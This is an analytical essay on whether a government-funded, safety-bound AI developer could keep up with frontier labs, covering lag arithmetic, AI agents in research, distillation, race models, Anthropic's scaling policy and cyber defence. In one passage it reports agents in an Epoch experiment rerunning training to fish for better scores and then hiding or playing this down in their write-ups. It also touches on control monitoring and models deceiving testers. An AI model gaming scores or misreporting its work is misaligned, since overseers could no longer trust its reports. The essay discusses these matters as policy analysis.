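WuDao and Falcon came close to the frontier once, and then their developers stopped competing for it. A government that wants a lasting developer has to know whether, after its first model, the developer would catch up, stay the same distance behind or fall further back each year.

A simple formula separates the causes. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

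lag after t months = starting lag + delay from safety duties + (1 − r)t

Here r is the number of months of frontier progress the developer makes in one month. Each month the frontier advances by one month and the developer by r months, so the lag changes by 1 − r months. The delay adds to the lag only once, provided the developer trains its next model while it tests the last one.

Suppose a developer starts three months behind, its safety duties add two months, and r is 0.8. After three years it is 3 + 2 + 0.2 × 36 = 12.2 months behind. More than half of that lag comes from its lower speed. At r = 0.9 the lag would be 8.6 months, and at r = 1.1 it would shrink to 1.4 months.

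Open-weight developers as a group have had an r of about 1. By Raschka's measure, their best model was 71 days behind at launch in July 2024 and 52 days behind in October 2026. But Meta made the first of those models and Moonshot the second. The group kept pace because another company took over when one fell back, and a single public developer would have no other company to take its place.

A developer's speed probably also depends on how far behind it is. A larger lag gives it more to copy, which speeds it up if copying is easier than discovering. A larger lag also means it has worse AI, which slows it down if its own AI does much of its research. The table starts from a lag of five months and r = 0.8, and changes r by 0.02 for each additional month of lag.

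| How speed responds to a growing lag | Lag after 3 years | Lag after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| It rises, because there is more to copy | 10 months | 13 months |
| It stays the same | 12 months | 19 months |
| It falls, because the developer's AI is worse | 16 months | 37 months |

In the top row the lag eventually settles at 15 months, where r reaches 1, but in the bottom row it never settles. The case for a fast follower depends on the top row being roughly right.

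### AI agents as staff

Leicht's view is close to the bottom row. He expects most of the workers at a frontier laboratory in 2027 to be AI agents, which will write and run the code while people mainly supply ideas. A developer with worse agents would therefore have a worse workforce for building its next agents. He concludes that an "eternal fast-follower" could never keep up with gains that compound at the frontier.

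The laboratories report large changes in how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, though the researchers also had more computing power by then. Code and experiments are inputs, however, so progress has not necessarily increased eightfold along with the code.

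A follower could rent the leaders' agents, and would then trail them only by the gap between the models the leaders sell and the ones they keep for themselves. But Leicht points out that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and he thinks its competitors might do the same. A government can also cut off access, as the Fable 5 order showed. Leicht suggests that OpenAI might sell a big contract to look friendlier than Anthropic, or that a project with plenty of chips could offer to run the foreign agents itself.

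Older agents can be much worse at this kind of work. PostTrainBench tests whether agents can improve a language model by training it further. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, reports that scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 within about six months. A developer limited to the older model would have had agents that scored less than half as high.

That doesn't make the whole laboratory half as fast, because people still do part of the work. If agents take over a share p of the work and do it k times faster than people, the laboratory speeds up by a factor of

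1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Suppose agents do half the work, and the leader's agents are ten times as fast as people while the follower's are three times as fast. The leader works 1.8 times as fast as it would without agents and the follower 1.5 times, so r is 0.83. If agents did nine-tenths of the work, the same agents would make the leader 5.3 times as fast and the follower 2.5 times, and r would be 0.48. Leicht's argument therefore depends heavily on how much of the research agents can do. It also depends on chips, since faster agents help little if their experiments have to wait for chips.

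### What agents have managed so far

Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Those tasks have a score that the model can raise. Inventing a new training method is harder, and an experiment at Epoch AI tested it directly.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each had to invent a method of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one, that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

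On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method slowed training, and at equal running times the part of it that counted achieved only 15% of the gain. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models hid or played down what they had done, so a person would have had to check everything.

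Other researchers ran a longer, less structured test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats.

This is decent evidence against the strongest form of Leicht's argument, at least for 2026. If the leaders' agents can't invent methods, people still have to, and a follower with good researchers can compete. But Epoch tested only one method, on models the laboratories had already released. And with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, an October result may soon be out of date.

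Epoch's follow-up tests are less encouraging for a developer that has fallen behind. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human researchers' paper. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the best score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several failures. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the paper. So copying a published method also takes skilled people, and a public developer can't yet rely on rented AI agents to do it.

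### Google DeepMind's two accounts

The most direct evidence on whether agents speed up a whole laboratory comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the same report. The share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

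In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His account suggests that agents have noticeably sped up the leader. If they had not, a follower with poor agents would lose almost nothing, and r could be close to 1.

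Both statements could be true. Agents might contribute a great deal while other parts of the work get harder, so the overall pace stays the same. A research speed-up also shows only once a finished model has the new capabilities, which is why METR (2026) calls the pace of capability progress "intrinsically a lagging metric". A speed-up that began in the late summer might not have been visible in October.

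A company also has reason to sound calm about self-improving AI in a safety report and excited about it in an interview during a run of launches. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives Kavukcuoglu some support, since it found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before. If agents caused all of that doubling, a follower with no agents would have an r of 0.5, other things being equal, and one with good rented agents would do much better.

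Google's year shows that a lag can close. In August SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, according to Sina's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). Google then launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November and is again close behind the leader. SemiAnalysis may have been too harsh. But closing a six-month lag in a year means moving at 1.5 times the frontier's speed, and Google had the means to do that. Its parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, and Google never lost its researchers, chips or customers. A public developer that fell behind because it lacked those things would not recover the same way.

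### How methods spread

Followers keep up partly by hiring. Leicht calls recruitment from the leading laboratories "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because researchers take what they know to their next employer and few secrets last. Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast methods improve implies that recruits who together knew everything a leader had learned in the past year would help a follower as much as a sixfold increase in compute.

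But unless new people keep arriving, that gain comes only once, and in the formula it reduces the starting lag without changing r. Leicht also expects this route to close, because laboratories increasingly keep their teams apart and, as AI systems take over internal work, fewer people need to know how everything is done.

Publication spreads ideas more slowly than hiring does, but it reaches everyone. Astra used the human researchers' method without looking it up, so a published idea can end up in the agents that every developer rents. The leading laboratories now publish little of their research, which limits how much a follower can gain this way.

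A third route is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It spares a developer many of the experiments and much of the human-written material that the stronger model's maker had to pay for. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Nobody outside those companies knows how much it helped. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an American official says Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

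Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. A start-up might risk breaking such terms, but a public developer would need permission, because a legislature or a court could demand its training records. A government could try to make that permission a condition of its large contracts with the companies, which may be one of the few advantages a public developer has over a private follower.

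Distillation also works only on models that the follower can use. If the American government reserved the best ones for itself and a few favoured buyers, as Leicht fears, the lag would grow even if the public developer were well run.

### Taking someone else's model

If its own training falls behind, a public developer can download the best open-weight model and adapt it. The model it offers then need never be further behind the frontier than the sum of the open-weight lag, the time needed to adapt the model and the delay from its safety duties. If open-weight models lag by three months, adaptation takes one month and testing takes two, the limit is six months.

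The developer in the first example starts five months behind the frontier and falls another fifth of a month behind every month. After five months, it would do better to adapt Kimi K3.1 Pro or its successor than to offer its own model. After three years, its own model would be 12 months behind, compared with six for an adapted one.

Adapting a base model can mean much more than changing its language or tone. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and that the two differ mainly in their post-training. For the newer model, Moonshot used substantially more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, across hundreds of kinds of task. A public developer could do the same with somebody else's base model if it had a lot of chips and staff who know how to keep such training stable.

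Several things could remove the limit, and in the United States security policy would probably be the first. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years, and recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

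A developer funded by the American government could hardly ignore such a rule. It would have to start from the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind. The limit would rise from six months to nine, and the developer's own models would stay ahead of its adapted ones for 20 months instead of five. The chairs also want the country to build up its own open models, and a public developer could be one way to do that. Their recommendations are not law, and other governments may judge the risk differently. But nobody can yet prove that a downloaded model has no hidden behaviour, which would be awkward for a minister to explain if hospitals were using one.

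Licences are a smaller obstacle. Meta's terms for Llama 4 gave no rights to companies based in the European Union, so a European public developer could not have built on the model, even though it was free to download almost everywhere else. But terms usually apply to a particular release, and a developer can choose another model if one is close enough in capability.

An end to open releases would do the most damage. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg (2026) reports in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Companies give models away for commercial reasons and can stop at any time. If they all stopped, a public developer that could only adapt existing models would be left with the last good open model and would fall behind by nearly a month every month. Existing copies would still work, so the developer would have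 some time to learn to train its own models.

Whether a developer that only adapts models is worth having depends mostly on its cost. Leicht would rather buy American models while they remain on sale than build a large public project to adapt them. But he accepts that followers weaken the American companies' bargaining position a little, and that owning a model allows specialised training on data too sensitive to share. He is happy for governments to encourage such companies through ordinary economic policy.

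A modest program to adapt released models would cost about $160 million a year, roughly a tenth of one percent of what Leicht's plan would spend annually. Half would pay for 200 people at $400,000 each, and the other half for 5,000 H100s at the price OpenAI paid for computing in 2025. The government would get tested models in its own languages, running on its own machines, but it would still depend on the companies that release the weights. Keeping a small team that trains models from scratch would provide some insurance against that dependence, even if its models were usually worse than the adapted ones.

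### What safety duties cost

Safety duties can add a fixed delay or slow a developer down every month, and the monthly slowdown sets it back far more. The table compares invented cases for a developer that would otherwise keep exact pace with the frontier.

| Duty | Assumption | Extra lag after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Two months, while work on the next model continues | 2 months |
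| Limits on training data | 50% more compute for the same result | 2.7 months |
| Security rules | All work is 5% slower | 1.8 months |
| Strict security rules | All work is 20% slower | 7.2 months |
| Testing during which research stops | Two months after every six months of work | 9 months |

The figure for data uses Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, methods become 50% more efficient in about 2.7 months, so a developer that needs 50% more compute is that far behind. Apertus suggests that real data restrictions can set a developer back this far or further, although its team had other handicaps.

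Testing adds to a public developer's lag only if it goes beyond what rivals already do. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long and covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Outsiders did some of the testing. Google still released four models in just over five weeks, so a public developer with similar duties might lose very little time. A developer legally required to prove safety before continuing, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, could be delayed for any length of time, because nobody knows how long the proof would take.

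A developer that treats its code as secret can't send it to agents running on a competitor's servers. It would have to run open-weight agents on its own machines, and these would be about three months behind the frontier, or six if Chinese models were forbidden. Strict security could therefore cause the shortage of good agents that Leicht fears, even if Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to sell theirs.

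Moonshot has provided one real measurement of how much capability a developer loses by restricting its training data. Before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The removal doubled the model's failure rate, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3, which had scored 33%.

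Testing whether general ability suffered would mean comparing versions of the model trained with and without the material on tasks unrelated to hacking. The available evidence is less direct. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot calls K3.1 Pro its most capable open-weight model in its size class and says it rivals the top American models at coding. In early December it led all open-weight models on the Progress Index. But it also had much more reinforcement learning than K3, and the gains from that training could be hiding a loss in general ability.

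However, the loss can't have been very large. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind the frontier when it came out, so the missing material set it back by at most 52 days, unless the full version would have been the best model in the world.

Moonshot itself chose a mild cut, and a model that scores 81% on a hacking test is still a capable hacker. A law might demand a score no higher than K3's 33%. Meeting that limit could remove far more useful ability, because finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in.

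## Whom a safety-bound developer behind the frontier still protects

A government would impose safety duties on its AI developer to protect people. But if those duties make the developer fall behind, the public will still be exposed to other developers' models, even if its own are very safe. Anthropic used similar reasoning in February 2026 to justify loosening its own rules. Its argument is the best-known one for the view that a careful developer behind the frontier protects no one.

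### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks since September 2023. The first version defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Version 3 dropped that promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet.

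Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones, though many people had read the old promise as unconditional. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if its rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will add to them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

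Under an appendix to the policy, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one had contained the risk. A developer that trails careless rivals meets neither condition. A public developer in that situation would have to keep a promise that Anthropic decided was not worth making. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, though it gave up the obligation to do so.

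Williams and Freund report a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher level could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A public developer's managers would have the same incentive under a law with a similar trigger, unless outsiders decided when a model had reached the level.

The two analysts disliked the new policy at first but later warmed to it. They agree that no company can solve the problem alone, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But they think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. They also argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should campaign harder for regulation. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, and some may now weaken theirs.

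A public developer's pause would be a weaker warning if the developer were behind the frontier. If a developer six months behind stops because its model has become too dangerous, the leaders will already have been running similarly capable models for half a year. If nothing terrible has happened in that time, most people will conclude that the developer is too cautious.

Other critics focus on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but says people had relied on the promise. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls Anthropic employees assuring him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier forward. When Anthropic abandoned that idea, the scaling policy became the new reassurance. Bloom had predicted that competition would erode such commitments. A statute would be harder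 to drop than a company policy, which is one argument for a charter. But it would not slow the developer's rivals unless it covered them too.

Anthropic also has an interest in its conclusion, since it sells the models that a pause would hold back. Oliver Habryka, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the senior employees involved have become very rich. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable. He wants Anthropic to stop building stronger models and to campaign for a general pause.

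Part of the argument may even favour a public developer. Anthropic (2026) says that some safeguards could be impossible for a single company. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. A government could give that help more readily to its own developer than to a private one.

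### When a careful team changes its rival's choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between AI developers. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

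A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so when e is 1 the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it lets its score fall to just above the follower's. Its safety s₁ is then s₂ + Δ. The follower could cut its own safety very slightly and win, which would be worth about s₂, or accept losing, which is worth (1 − e)s₁. The race settles where overtaking gains the follower nothing, so s₂ = (1 − e)s₁. Combining the two equations gives

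s₁ = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is at least e. The table shows the result for an enmity of 0.5.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | None |

A follower more than 0.5 behind has no effect on the leader, but a closer one causes the leader to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

In the original model, both teams are free to lower their safety. The same rules can be applied when a law holds one team to full safety. If this careful team leads by Δ, its rival can win only by lowering its own safety to just below 1 − Δ. Winning is then worth about 1 − Δ to the rival, and letting the careful team win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 0.5, the rival gives up if the careful team's lead is 0.5 or more. If the lead is only 0.3, the rival overtakes with a safety of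 0.7, and the chance of disaster is 30%.

When the careful team is behind, the leader can take every precaution and still beat it, so the careful team neither pushes the leader to cut corners nor restrains it. If a second private company is 0.1 behind the leader, the chance of disaster is 80% with or without the careful team. This case resembles December 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together and any public developer is far behind all three.

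The government could change this result by taking the second company out of the race, for example by merging it into the careful developer. If the next private rival were then 0.4 behind the leader, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes one race with one winner and a disaster that ruins everyone equally. The direction of the effects is more useful than their size, and it depends on how much the teams mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing then hurts less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If the promise halved e to 0.25, a leader 0.1 ahead would choose a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. A public developer might have a similar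 effect on governments, since a country with a decent model of its own has less to fear from a rival's victory.

Later models differ on whether competitors ever hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to work at every moment. When they are level, both pause if their capabilities are only a little above what is safe, and both race if they are far above it. Faster progress in safety research makes pausing more likely, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race however large the risk is, because a catastrophe would hurt them all equally, whoever caused it, so the risk cancels out of each one's decision.

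*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country that loses a safe race keeps more when the winner's advantage is smaller, so a smaller advantage leaves less reason to race. All three models have two players, with no third player far behind. A careful developer can take some hope from them if it is level with its rivals, but little if it trails.

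### Adding a safe developer or replacing a risky one

A short calculation shows the same thing without game theory. Suppose three private developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Now suppose a government sets up a developer whose chance is one-tenth as high, or 0.2%.

| What happens | Combined chance of catastrophe |
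|---|---|
| Three private developers at 2% each | 5.9% |
| The public developer joins them | 6.1% |
| The public developer replaces one of them | 4.2% |
| It joins them, and its work cuts their risk to 1.5% each | 4.6% |
| It joins them, and the extra competition raises their risk to 2.5% each | 7.5% |

The inputs are invented, but whatever their values, adding a safe developer can't reduce total risk unless it displaces risky development or makes it safer. With these inputs, a small improvement would justify the newcomer, because cutting each rival's risk from 2% to 1.93% would offset the 0.2% the newcomer adds.

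A private company that loses a tenth of its sales to a public developer can still train the same dangerous model, as long as investors keep funding it. It might even rush its next model to win those customers back. To remove the company's risk, a government would have to merge it, shut it down, or legally hold it to the same duties as the public developer. A trailing public developer can do none of these by itself, so most of its value has to come from indirect effects.

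### People who use its models

The developer's own users are the most likely to benefit. A ministry whose AI leaks fewer records and makes fewer unauthorised changes to its files is better off, whatever happens at the frontier. But the ministry benefits only if it uses the public model, and a long lag gives it good reason to choose another. Even then, the protection is limited, because a hospital that runs the safest model in the country can still lose its records to a hacker who uses a different one.

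Adapting another developer's model makes the job harder. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology that could also be used to make weapons. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A public developer that built on such a model would have to add the safeguards itself.

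It would also have to keep the finished model on its own servers if it wanted those safeguards to last. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor the copies nor recall them. Withholding the weights conflicts with the openness that many advocates of public AI want. A developer could release only its weaker models, but outsiders would then have to trust its judgement about which models were too dangerous to release.

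### Safety research from behind

Anthropic's claim that a careful developer loses its ability to do safety research matters more, because research is the easiest way for a small developer to make large ones safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a model by Joe Carlsmith that helps show what a trailing developer could contribute. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range it knows how to handle. It can widen that range through safety research, test how close it is to the limit, or hold its capabilities back.

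Holding back protects the world only if the developer's own models are among the most dangerous. Its safety research can help even if they are not, because a method that lets one developer safely handle more capable models can do the same for another. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a race leaves less time to study the models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. A developer that stays with last year's models has that time, but its results help the leaders only if they also hold for newer models.

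When Geoffrey Irving joined AISI, he thought most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls that "a bad take". He now thinks only some of that research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs large-scale reinforcement learning or full access to the inner workings of the best models. People in the companies easily come to see that work as the whole field, he says, and their research covers a fairly narrow set of strategies, which may not be enough.

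Irving was about to found an independent research organisation, so he had an interest in this conclusion, just as Anthropic has in the opposite one. But he knows both kinds of workplace. He gives the example of AISI's research on controlling AI systems that might work against their operators. When that research began, no company had such controls, so the institute's researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. The example shows that outsiders can study a safeguard before the leading companies use it, though Irving doesn't claim that AISI's work led them to adopt it.

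The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because different kinds of research need different models. A proof about how an AI agent would behave needs no model, and researchers can learn a lot about how neural networks work internally by studying small ones. But if models can deceive their testers only above a certain level of capability, nobody can study that behaviour in weaker models. A developer six months behind could first study it six months after the leaders, when their models could already handle tasks about three times as long as its own could.

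AISI doesn't build frontier models, so its record supports the case for independent research more than the case for a public developer. A developer can also control training. For instance, it could train the same model with and without hacking material, a comparison that is missing for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to a finished model, or even to its weights, isn't enough to do this. A public developer could run such experiments on models well below the frontier and publish all the results, including embarrassing ones. The leading developers would have to trust those results enough to use them, or a regulator would have to require it.

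### Teaching the state, and judging the companies

A government might learn enough to regulate AI well by building it, but it can also learn a great deal by testing other people's models. Irving recalls that in his first days at AISI, officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. More recently, the British government and others took up AISI's findings about Anthropic's Mythos models.

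A similar American government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Neither government had to train a frontier model to learn such things. Evaluators also need far fewer staff than frontier developers, so a country that mainly wants to understand AI should start with an evaluator.

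A government learns the drawbacks of safeguards by building models itself. If a company tells a regulator that a safeguard would delay its next model by three months, an evaluator may have no way to check that claim. A public developer that has used the same safeguard knows how long it took and how many good requests it blocked by mistake. Economists call this yardstick competition, in which a regulator judges one firm's costs by those of another.

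In its policy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is much better than its own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. The competitor doesn't have to be at the frontier, so a public developer could publish a safeguard, along with its costs and test results, and ask why Anthropic hadn't adopted it. However, Anthropic says it would not necessarily delay a model to catch up, so its effort might have no deadline.

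The comparison works only if the two developers' models are similar enough that a safety measure adds similar overhead to both. A filter that adds little overhead to a model for answering questions may add much more to an agent that works alone for 27 hours. Both models should also face the same outside tests. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress, and a public developer that judged its own progress would be no better as a basis for comparison.

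### A supply when others stop

A slightly older public model could also serve as a stopgap if a company failed or a government repeated the Fable 5 cutoff, but only if it would not fail for the same reason as the main supply. A public model that runs on a private company's cloud gives little protection against that company's collapse. One that runs on imported chips gives only temporary protection against a hostile exporter, though chips already installed would keep working. The public model would also need spare capacity for a sudden rush of users.

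As long as companies keep releasing good open-weight models, a tested copy of one would provide much of this protection more cheaply. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one benefit of open-weight models is that their providers cannot change or withdraw them.

### Cyber defence

A model that can find software flaws helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. A public developer could therefore protect the whole country, including people who never use its models, by finding flaws in hospitals' and power companies' software before attackers do. To do this with its own model, it must be closer to the frontier than the attackers are.

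Many attackers can use open-weight models, which lag behind the closed frontier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The estimate is for publicly available models.

AISI measured a somewhat shorter lag. In July it put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months earlier in a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step test that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On short tasks, it matched models released only four months before it. In December AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs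 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

Some tests show no lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known vulnerabilities, better than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks.

The defenders' head start can be written as

head start = attackers' lag − defenders' lag − time to find, repair and install.

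The table is for the case where the last part takes two months. It shows the defenders' head start, in months, when they use a public developer's own model. A negative number means the attackers have the head start.

| Public developer's lag on hacking skill | Attackers 6.5 months behind | Attackers 4 months behind | Attackers at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | −1 | −5 |
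| 6 months | −1.5 | −4 | −8 |

A developer that only adapts open-weight models can't have a head start by this measure. Attackers can download the same model on the same day, while the developer still has to adapt and test its version. Duties to limit the model's hacking ability lengthen the lag. A law could avoid part of that problem by letting the developer keep a stronger version for vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

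The right-hand column matters because some attackers have better tools than open-weight models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its own model, Claude, to carry out a large espionage campaign almost entirely autonomously. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber defence to governments, so it has an interest in alarming them. But a state that can steal or build a frontier model will not wait six months for an open-weight one.

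Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks the capability gap matters less than who adopts the tools and how fast. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. If he is right, even a trailing model could do a lot of good by checking millions of lines of public-sector code that nobody has looked at for years. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used an open-weight model to defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web. SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster.

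Saxe's argument also counts against building a public model for this purpose. He wants defenders to have the best closed models, and a government could pay for hospitals to use them. A public model would be more useful for code too secret to send to a company, or if the companies restricted access.

Sometimes developers fix a flaw but the fix is slow to reach users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to attacks that needed only one click from the victim, and succeeded for six releases at about $1,000 each. Firefox's users needed the updates sooner. A model better at finding flaws would not have helped them, since the developers had already found and fixed these.

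People to fix vulnerabilities are also in short supply. In October, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain. A public developer that sent hospitals another thousand warnings might add to that strain. It would help more by writing and testing the fixes and paying engineers to install them.

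### How it could make things worse

False reassurance is the more likely harm. A minister who can point to a safe national model may feel less need to regulate the private ones, and voters may assume that the government has AI under control. But in the calculation above, the public developer accounts for only about a thirtieth of the combined risk. Making it perfectly safe would reduce the total only from 6.1% to 5.9%, so a government that judged its AI policy by its own developer's record would overlook most of the risk.

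A public developer could also draw careful people away from the frontier companies, where their caution matters most. If it recruited its safety team from Anthropic and Google, its own models would be safer, but the people still building the most capable models might be less cautious on average. Its founders could reduce this problem by recruiting from universities and sharing their safety work with the companies.

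A safety-bound developer could also do harm by adding a competitor to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team always increases the danger when every team knows the others' capabilities. With enmity and the range of capabilities both set at 1, the average chance of disaster is n/(n + 1) for n teams, so it rises from 67% with two teams to 75% with three and 80% with four. If each team knows only its own capability, adding a team can reduce the danger, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

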